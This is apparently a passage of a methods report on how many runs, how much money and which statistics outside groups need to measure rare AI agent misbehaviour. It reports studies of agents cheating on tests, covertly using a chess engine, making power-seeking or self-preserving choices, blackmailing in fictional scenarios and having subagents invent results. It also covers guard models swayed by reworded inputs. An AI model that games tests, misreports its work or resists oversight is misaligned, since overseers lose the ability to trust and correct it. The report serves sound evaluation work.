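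*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) used a paired design. Its main experiment ran an agent on 30 security tasks under four conditions, with five random seeds per task and condition, for 600 runs. The analysis matched runs by task and seed, though matching by seed probably added little because agents' runs diverge so early. The study also averaged the differences within each task and tested those averages, which guards against counting five runs of one task as five independent pieces of evidence.

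### Small samples and unreliable judges

The usual formulas for standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Fifty runs per condition may be too few for that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formulas on simulated data, for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The results were worse with fewer questions.

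Suppose an agent cheats in 5 of 50 runs. The usual formula gives an interval of 1.7% to 18.3%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is 4.3% to 21.4%. The difference matters in safety work because the usual formula understates the highest plausible rate of cheating. If the agent cheats in none of the 50 runs, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the agent will never cheat.

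In the simulations, Miller's formulas for clustered and paired data also produced intervals that missed the true value too often when samples were small. Bowyer and colleagues got better results with Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the data. These methods can include the clusters or the pairing directly, and they add very little computation compared with running the models. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that they work well with thousands. A study of long agent runs will rarely have that many, so a group on a small budget should follow Miller's advice on designing the comparison but calculate its intervals with Bowyer's Bayesian methods.

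These formulas don't account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge labels too many runs as cheating, more runs won't correct the bias, just as they won't correct for a token budget that is too small. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a researcher would have reported.

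Some of the judge's error cancels out in a comparison if the judge is equally strict in both conditions. It won't cancel if the conditions change how the agent writes. For instance, an unwatched agent might explain its shortcuts more openly, so the judge notices them more often. Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't fully solve this, because the difference is in the transcript. A group can check for this problem by regrading a sample of its runs with a different judge and reworded instructions. Regrading 200 short transcripts at 2 cents each costs $4, while regrading 200 agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens each costs about $80, the price of eight more runs.

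## How many runs does a rare behaviour need?

Cheating in one run out of ten is easy to find, but some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as an agent sabotaging its user's work, may be so rare that even a large study can miss it. If an agent does something once in 1,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that it won't happen in a study of 500 runs. Such rare behaviour could still matter a great deal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of requests a day, so something that happens once in a million requests would happen thousands of times daily.

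The number of runs a group needs depends on whether it wants to claim that a behaviour can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it happens less often than some limit.

### Showing that it can happen

One run with a clear transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects such runs. In 25 of its cases, the agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These cases don't give a rate for either behaviour, because the collection includes only runs that went wrong. No agent in the collection managed to disable a monitor, but for the same reason, this doesn't show how rarely agents would manage it.

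Agreeing on what the agent did can be the harder problem. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 runs it secretly used a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. Hoang wondered whether a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, and added a definition that excluded them. Astra then did not use the engine in any of five runs.

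These 25 runs are plenty to show that the definition mattered. If it had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five runs without the engine were exactly the five with the definition. But five runs without cheating are weak evidence that Astra has stopped. A model that used the engine in 45% of its games would play five in a row without it about one time in 20.

### Measuring the rate

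A rate applies to the tasks tested and the method used to check for the behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares estimates of cheating on cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks, audited every transcript, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. These estimates span about a hundredfold range, probably partly because the studies tested different models and counted different things, so a cheating rate means little without those details.

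Even with the tasks and the checking settled, a low rate takes many runs to measure. Suppose a group wants a 95% interval that extends half the rate either side, so that 1% comes out as 0.5% to 1.5%. For a low rate,

runs needed ≈ 15 ÷ rate

The group has to see the behaviour about 15 times, however rare it is. That takes about 1,500 runs at a rate of 1% and about 15,000 at 0.1%.

### The rule of three

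Now suppose the group never sees the behaviour. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the group can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%, and after 3,000 clean runs that it is below 1 in 1,000. The approximation works well for more than about 30 runs. For Hoang's five runs, the exact equation gives the 45% mentioned above.

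| Rate | Clean runs to rule it out | Cost at $10 a run | Runs to measure it to within half its value | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $290 | 140 | $1,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 | 1,500 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | 15,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | 150,000 | $1.5 million |

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $420 with the cheating study's 14-cent runs and about $750,000 with 14-hour runs at $251 each.

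The rule also shows that the absence of a behaviour in a small sample proves little. Kouremetis audited 1,518 transcripts, or one run for each combination of model, task and instructions. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The other 14 didn't, but each had only 23 runs, so any of them could have a cheating rate as high as 12%.

Drug researchers have used the rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applied it when planning a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected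 about 16 cases from causes unrelated to the drug, so they added a control group. An AI study needs a control group too if the behaviour has innocent causes. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file by mistake, so the study needs to test whether it does so more often when it has something to gain.

A group that budgets for exactly 3,000 runs also risks falling short, because if the behaviour occurs even once, 3,000 runs are too few to support the claim. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, well below the limit, there is only a 22% chance that the behaviour never occurs in 3,000 runs. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate has to be about 1 in 13,000. If the behaviour occurs once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the group needs roughly 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

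### What the judge misses

When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to agents. Runs with no detected misbehaviour are very weak evidence that it is rare if they stop before the agent has had a chance to misbehave, or if the judge would have missed it.

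If the judge catches a fraction s of the real cases, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If the judge misses half the cases of the behaviour, 3,000 runs with none flagged rule out only rates above 1 in 500. False alarms also have to be checked. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of runs without the behaviour. In 3,000 runs, it will flag about 30 of these and three that do show the behaviour, and someone has to read all 33 to tell them apart. At two hours each and $50 an hour, that costs $3,300, which is affordable next to the $30,000 for the runs. Checking for missed cases is much more expensive, because they could be anywhere in the other 2,967 transcripts.

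### Three thousand runs of what?

The rule of three assumes independent runs. A group with 30 scenarios might run each one 100 times to reach 3,000 runs. If the behaviour never appears, the upper limit on its average rate across those scenarios is 1 in 1,000, even if the rate differs between scenarios. The limit for any single scenario is 3%, because each has only 100 runs.

The claim about scenarios in general is far weaker. Suppose 2% of all the scenarios the group might have written provoke the behaviour every time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 1 in 50. There is a 55% chance that none of the group's 30 scenarios provokes it and all 3,000 runs are clean. If the group had instead written 3,000 scenarios and run each once, it would almost certainly have found about 60 failures. When the group doesn't know how much rates differ between scenarios, it is safest to use the number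 of scenarios in the formula instead of the number of runs. Thirty clean scenarios rule out only rates above about 10%, however often the group repeats them.

Writing 3,000 scenarios by hand at $100 each would cost $300,000, ten times the cost of the runs. A model can write them for much less, but if it only rewords a few basic scenarios, the clustering problem returns.

Even thousands of varied scenarios can all miss the same behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Many clean runs of agents working alone would not have revealed this. Because agents in a network influence one another, a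 run with 256 of them also provides much less information than 256 separate runs.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in the kind of situation the group sampled, and applying that limit to other situations requires a separate argument.

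### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Each model's rate was averaged over 25 scenarios, and the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With one variant for each of the 25 scenarios, that would be 125 runs per model. The true number is probably higher, because 125 runs can only produce rates that are multiples of 0.8%, and several of the published rates, such as 4.1%, are not. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as an interval from 140 independent runs.

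The next table lists the sample sizes that the usual formula gives for some of the published rates, assuming those rates are the true ones and the target is 80% power.

| Models | Rates | Independent runs per model | Cost for both at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 16,400 | $328,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 580 | $11,600 |
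| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 340 | $6,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 | 4.1% and 50.9% | 11 | $220 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when the behaviour occurs only a few times. A standard correction raises the 340 to about 400 and the 11 to about 15. With or without it, a student could show that Grok 4.7 cheats more than Fable 5.2, but almost no outside group could show which of the two OpenAI models cheats more.

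With only 125 runs each, Astra's 0.8% would be one cheat and Fable's 4.1% about five. If two models were equally likely to cheat and cheated six times between them, the split would be at least this uneven 22% of the time. The choice of scenarios also matters, since a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The tracker is therefore good evidence that Astra and Fable both cheat far less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but weak evidence that Astra cheats less than Fable.

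### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. A request can be dangerous even if the first reply to it is harmless, so they considered each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability isn't zero.

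The method extrapolates from the requests with the highest probabilities:

1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score found there back to a probability.

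The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of requests start at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% at 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms are −4 and −3, so the factor is 0.75. The logarithms for the top 0.01% and 0.001% are then −2.25 and −1.69, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The worst of 1,000 requests would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 replies, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50.

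Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates matter most here because they give false reassurance.

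They also varied the instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the sample has made the model prefer the bad option, and in those cases the errors were 14 points and, for the simpler method, 18. The tests all used multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real tools might act differently.

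The method assumes the test requests resemble the ones the model will later receive, which fails if attackers adapt. It also assumes the sample is large enough to reach the extreme part of the distribution. When the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual request can change its slope.

The biggest obstacle for an outside group is probably the cost of estimating the probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A group can do that with an open-weight model, but there is no similar shortcut for the probability that an agent will sabotage a project over 200 steps.

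The alternative is to run each request many times. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million replies in total. They used much of that sample to check their forecasts, but even a forecast from 1,000 requests would take 100,000 replies. That would cost $14,000 at 14 cents per reply, or $1 million at $10 per reply. A group could reduce the cost by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the ten most dangerous. But this version of the method still needs ten requests that produce the behaviour at least occasionally, so it can't extrapolate from a study in which no run produced it.

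### Searching where failures are likely

A group that mainly wants to find failures can choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested one such method, Thompson sampling. For each scenario, the software keeps a range of plausible failure rates that narrows as results come in. Before each run, it draws a random rate from each range, multiplies it by a score from 1 to 5 for how much a failure would matter, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios that have failed come up often, and untried ones still get a chance because their ranges are wide. The full version also predicts which untried scenarios are likely to fail from features such as whether they involve a payment.

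Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios to compare strategies for choosing which scenario to run next. With a budget of 50 runs, Thompson sampling found 86% of the failures that a perfectly informed search could have found, weighted by importance. Spreading the runs evenly found 25%, mainly because it used about a third of the runs on 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed. Thompson sampling used less than 3% of its runs on those. Most of the gain didn't require sophisticated statistics, since a simple rule that favoured important scenarios with high failure rates found 82%.

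These failures were common, however, and mostly came from a lack of competence. The reported failures per dollar imply that 50 evenly spread runs found about 22 failures. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the search will usually have no failures to learn from in its first few hundred runs, and it can do better than chance only if the researchers already know fairly well which scenarios are dangerous.

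The search also overstates how often the agent fails, because it is designed to pick scenarios where the agent fails. In the same 50 runs, Thompson sampling found about 44 failures, a rate of 87%, though the agent's real failure rate was about 43%. Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to optimising a prompt until the model misbehaves. This can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss common ones if the search covers the wrong prompts.

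A group can correct for an uneven choice of scenarios if it knows how common each type is. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs on ordinary scenarios, which make up 90% of the total, and in 40% of runs on the rest, for an overall rate of 4.9%. If the group's search uses the risky type for 80% of its runs, the agent will cheat in about 32% of all runs, but weighting the two rates by 90% and 10% brings the estimate back to 4.9%. The correction is less reliable for a scenario that the search dropped after one or two runs without cheating, since its true rate could still be high. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating such a scenario as safe.

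A simpler solution is to split the budget. If each run costs $10, a group with $5,000 could use 200 runs to search for failures and the other 300 to test randomly chosen scenarios, once each. If the agent cheats during the search but in none of the 300 random runs, the group can report that it does cheat, but in less than about 1% of runs on scenarios chosen this way.

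## What have outside groups spent, and what samples did it buy?

The studies described here cost outside groups between about $9 and $40,000 each, but spending more did not reliably buy a larger sample. Some of the cheapest studies made thousands of calls to a model, while one recent project spent more than $5,000 on three runs.

### Leaderboards and research benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) has one of the best-documented costs. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 at 2025 prices, or $1.84 each. The average run used only about 115,000 tokens.

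The amounts behind that average vary widely. The table gives Hugging Face's figures from April 2026 for seven of the nine benchmarks. A pass is one attempt at every task in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | One pass covers | Cheapest pass | Most expensive pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 | 410 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Requests to an airline's customer service | $0.31 | $180 | 580 |
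| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 | $625 | 5,200 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers whose results the agent reproduces | $2 | $510 | 260 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 | $1,600 | 400 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 | 320 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web research | $7.80 | $2,829 | 360 |

Much of the range comes from token prices, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent's setup also affects the cost. Another project, Exgentic, spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations on identical tasks, and the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest.

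Higher spending often did not improve results. On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, one agent completed 40% for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171. Chance could easily explain the two-point difference in success, but not the ninefold difference in cost. A group that first tried both agents in a small pilot could have run the cheaper one on the full benchmark nine times for the price of running the other once.

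HAL ran each configuration only once. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats, which it considers statistically credible, would raise the bill to about $320,000. If differences between tasks account for 74% of the variance, the median Zhou and colleagues found for code, the extra $280,000 would narrow the confidence interval for performance on tasks in general by only 12%. Repeats are much more useful for measuring an agent's consistency. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which success can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on this problem.

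Testing one agent once on PaperBench's 20 papers costs far more, about $9,500 including grading by the cheaper judge. Three attempts per paper with six models would cost more than $150,000. Because many groups couldn't afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version for about $4,200 in which the agent writes the code but doesn't run the experiments. These figures are all for o1, which is now an old model. A current agent could cost more or less, since token prices and the length of runs have changed.

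### METR's thousand runs

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR makes six runs on each task, or about 1,000 in total. The procedure, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four main steps:

1. Get access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
2. Launch six runs on each task in a separate, larger set.
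3. Restart runs when the software breaks, and repair faulty tasks.
4. Check that the token budget was large enough, and search the runs for cheating with language models, keywords and human readers. Several people then review the suspicious runs.

The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. At $10 per run, the average for AISI's cyber runs, the inference would cost $10,000. METR says its capacity is limited, and it doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

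Running an agent six times on one task gives less information about its performance on tasks in general than running it once on each of six tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, six runs of one task would give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

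But new tasks are expensive. METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them, and its current set can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. One person's attempt at a 20-hour task would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour, about four times as much as the 14-hour MirrorCode run.

### Safety studies for a few dollars

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) spent $8.96 on API calls to three models for *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*. They studied whether superficial wording affects the decisions of guards, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

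One outside group took 64 recorded steps from an existing dataset and made four edited versions of each, giving 320 inputs including the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each input three times, and the 960 calls cost $3.41. GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.48. GPT-5.5 judged each input only once but cost $5.07, because its tokens are much more expensive.

Renaming a tag around text from outside sources lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 percentage points. Replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.5 points. Luna's decisions hardly changed.

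The calls were cheap because each step already existed as text, so no agent had to run. For each step, Haiku read about 3,400 tokens once and wrote about 33, while a 200-step agent run can process 20 million tokens. The study on emotional content described earlier also used short single calls.

For the guard study, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose a small, fixed set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps from each of four domains. The 95% range for the effect of renaming the tag is wide, from −15.0 to −2.5 points. Cost can't explain the small sample, because Haiku could have judged all 673 steps with that tag in the dataset for about $36 at the same price per call.

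This kind of study can measure how a guard judges a recorded action, but finding out what an agent would do after the guard blocked the action requires running the agent.

### Large samples from small teams

Harvard Business School funded Vaid's single-author study of how cheating spreads, which used 20,111 agents. The paper doesn't report the inference cost, but it was probably modest. Of the agents, 16,129 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of these worked on a short programming problem and could make at most 20 tool calls. At the $0.18 per task that Luna cost on the Artificial Analysis index, the Luna agents would have cost about $2,900.

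The total overstates the number of distinct agents because it counts an agent once for each round it worked. One experiment with 408 agents over three rounds adds 1,224. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, with six runs on each of 14 problems. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating each experiment's statistical power in advance, and 84 was more than enough to detect effects as large as the rise from 4% to 94% after agents saw a cheat that had been accepted.

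The samples were less adequate for other questions. Of the 20,111 agents, 9,167 belonged to a single experiment with 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to each other. The effective sample for comparing the two kinds of network is closer to 12 than to 9,167, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs on 14 problems with an accepted cheat in view. By the rule of three, that result rules out only cheating rates above about 3.6%, even for those problems alone.

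Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), at the University of Dhaka and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, ran an even larger study, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, with 202,290 runs across 16 models. Their agents handled everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password or sending a payment. The researchers then added complications, such as a message from one of the user's contacts asking the agent to do something different. The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the complications were present.

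The researchers kept the study manageable by using simulated apps and short runs. An agent could take at most 70 steps, and fewer than 1% of runs reached that limit. Ordinary software graded the runs, so the researchers didn't have to pay for a judge. Small differences in price still matter with so many runs. The study would have cost about $2,000 at one cent per run and about $20,000 at ten cents.

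### What three budgets buy

The next table shows how many runs three budgets would buy at the prices of a short call, an average AISI cyber run and a 14-hour run. The smallest budget, $1,000, might suit an individual or a small team without a grant. The middle one is enough for a project with several expensive runs, and the largest, $40,000, is what HAL cost. The figures in brackets are the minimum detectable effects for a comparison of two conditions, assuming independent runs and a 10% baseline rate of cheating.

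| Budget | Runs at $0.10 | Runs at $10 | Runs at $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 (1.7 points) | 100 (22 points) | 4 (too few to compare) |
| $10,000 | 100,000 (0.5 points) | 1,000 (6 points) | 40 (37 points) |
| $40,000 | 400,000 (0.3 points) | 4,000 (3 points) | 160 (17 points) |

A group with $1,000 will probably run out of good tasks before it runs out of money if its runs are short. With 14-hour runs, even $40,000 is too little to reliably detect a doubling of the cheating rate. These figures are optimistic because the same budget must also cover pilots, grading and crashed runs.

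Government institutes can work on a larger scale, as AISI did with the nearly 24,000 runs in the main experiment of its token-budget study.

Some outside groups also receive help in kind. For example, OpenAI gave API credits to a team from Princeton and other institutions that was testing whether agents can do AI research. Credits reduce what a group spends on runs, but it can't use them to pay people to read the results.

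### Where the sample was too small

Lia and Roy Dipta ran 13 of their models four times on every version of every task. They ran the other three, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only once because of their compute budget.

This did little harm to the main result. Fable's success rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0% when all the complications were present. The 56.0% is based on 618 tasks, so its 95% interval is about four points either side, or somewhat wider because the tasks come in groups of three similar ones. A 40-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

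The missing repeats matter more for measuring consistency. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks at least once in four attempts than it solved every time, and the gap grew from 9 percentage points without complications to 27 with all of them. The strongest of the 13 models generally became less consistent in this way, but without repeats we can't tell whether Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra would too. Repeating the tests for all three models that lack repeats would take another 33,102 runs, which would cost about $3,300 at ten cents per run or $33,000 at a dollar per run.

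*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether two models, acting as agents, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia took part. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, but only once per task in each language.

Seah and colleagues say that this made statistically significant findings difficult, and that a two-point difference amounts to about three tasks. If the tasks in different languages were independent, the exercise could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more between two languages. Pairing each task with its translation would allow it to detect smaller differences. The larger of the two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, so the languages with the highest and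 lowest rates probably differ, but the order of those in between is much less certain.

In other studies, the sample that matters is the number of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by five independent researchers, examined whether different agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off, because models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in recorded runs were worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves (rank correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

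The early result was probably a fluke. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a group that stopped at seven models could easily have published a trade-off that doesn't exist.

Even the larger sample was too small for some purposes. Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with how often models used blackmail or leaked information in fictional scenarios, but that comparison had only about 35% statistical power. The largest correlation in their main analysis was 0.37, and detecting one of that size with 80% power would take about 55 models. Running the same 18 models more often wouldn't solve the problem, because the comparison needs more models.

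### A few long runs, read closely

A group that can afford only a few long runs can still learn a lot by reading them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) based *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* on five. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so that it couldn't look up the answer. The agent had access to GPUs and, in each main run, six days and $3,000 in API credits. One of that paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

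The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 on different papers. One was about whether the personality traits of language models can be separated and controlled, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. Two earlier pilot runs used the same model without reasoning. A fifth run repeated the tabular data question with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the failures were specific to one model or scaffold.

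The reviewers rejected both main papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate well. Twelve collaborators had predicted a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would be rejected 49% of the time.

In the logs, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests on weak data. An automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their API budget unspent.

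The agents did all the engineering and solved every technical problem except one bug in the scaffold, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, so a grader who saw only the final paper would not have known about them.

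The three runs with reasoning used more than $5,000 in API calls. The same money would buy about 50,000 short runs, but short runs couldn't show how an agent responds to several days of bad results. The logs are good evidence that these failures can happen, and the failures' recurrence with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they aren't specific to Opus. The logs are very weak evidence of how often the failures happen across research questions, because there were only two questions.

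One long run can also make an agent look better than it is. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on research problems from published papers. In a single run, an agent beat the solution from a paper that had been a Spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but *ResearchGym* stresses that agents manage this only occasionally. A group that had seen only that run might have concluded that agents can already do excellent research.

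Close reading also depends heavily on the reader's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' main weaknesses as a lack of creativity and judgement, but some coauthors prefer other explanations, such as an inability to abandon an early idea. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They have released the expert reviews and the detailed logs for one of the two papers, so others can check part of their interpretation.

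### Does the money run out first?

Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government institutes and journalists now hit budget limits before technical ones. That is probably right for repeated runs of frontier agents. Lia and Roy Dipta cut their sample because of budget limits, and Nabi and colleagues dropped a planned test of a frontier model because they couldn't afford it.

In many other studies, staff time seems at least as important. Kapoor and colleagues say that before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At $50 an hour, setting up nine benchmarks would cost $18,000, nearly half the cost of all HAL's runs. That estimate doesn't include building the software that ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

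Outside groups also had to deal with problems that money alone wouldn't have prevented. OpenAI removed a setting from its API, which broke several scaffolds. Some hosting companies changed the model behind a name without telling customers. After paying for one set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that a scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the agent, and they had to exclude the results. A group without experienced engineers might not have noticed these problems.

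In the joint government exercise, human work probably cost much more than inference. The main test needed 2,808 runs, which would have cost $2,808 at a dollar each. But the institutes also translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and people assessed the agents' behaviour in every language. If each run took ten minutes to assess, that was 468 hours of work, or $23,400 at $50 an hour. The institutes couldn't safely leave the assessment to automated judges, because the two they tried disagreed with the human assessors in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They could have repeated every run five times fairly cheaply, but assessing all the repeats would have been expensive.

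Kirgis and colleagues had money left over, but they could study only two papers because each one required an expert on its exact question and days of reviewing. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, but Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which a larger budget would not have changed.

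## Which savings leave the result sound?

When money does run out first, the simplest way to save is to wait longer for answers by using batch processing. A group submits many requests together, and the provider answers them within a set period, usually 24 hours. Anthropic charged half its standard prices for this in 2025. As of September 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs counts five providers offering a batch discount: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. At half price, the original cheating study would cost $140 instead of $280.

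The group still gets answers from the same model, so the discount shouldn't affect the result. The main risk is finding a mistake in the instructions a day later, after paying for 2,000 useless replies. Testing the instructions first on a few dozen requests at full price will usually reveal the mistake.

Batch processing works poorly for agents because an agent can't take its next step until it has seen the result of the last one. A 200-step run would need 200 batches in a row, which would take more than eight days at an hour per batch. A group could advance all its runs together, one step per batch, but Anthropic releases no results until the whole batch has finished, so one slow request would delay every run.

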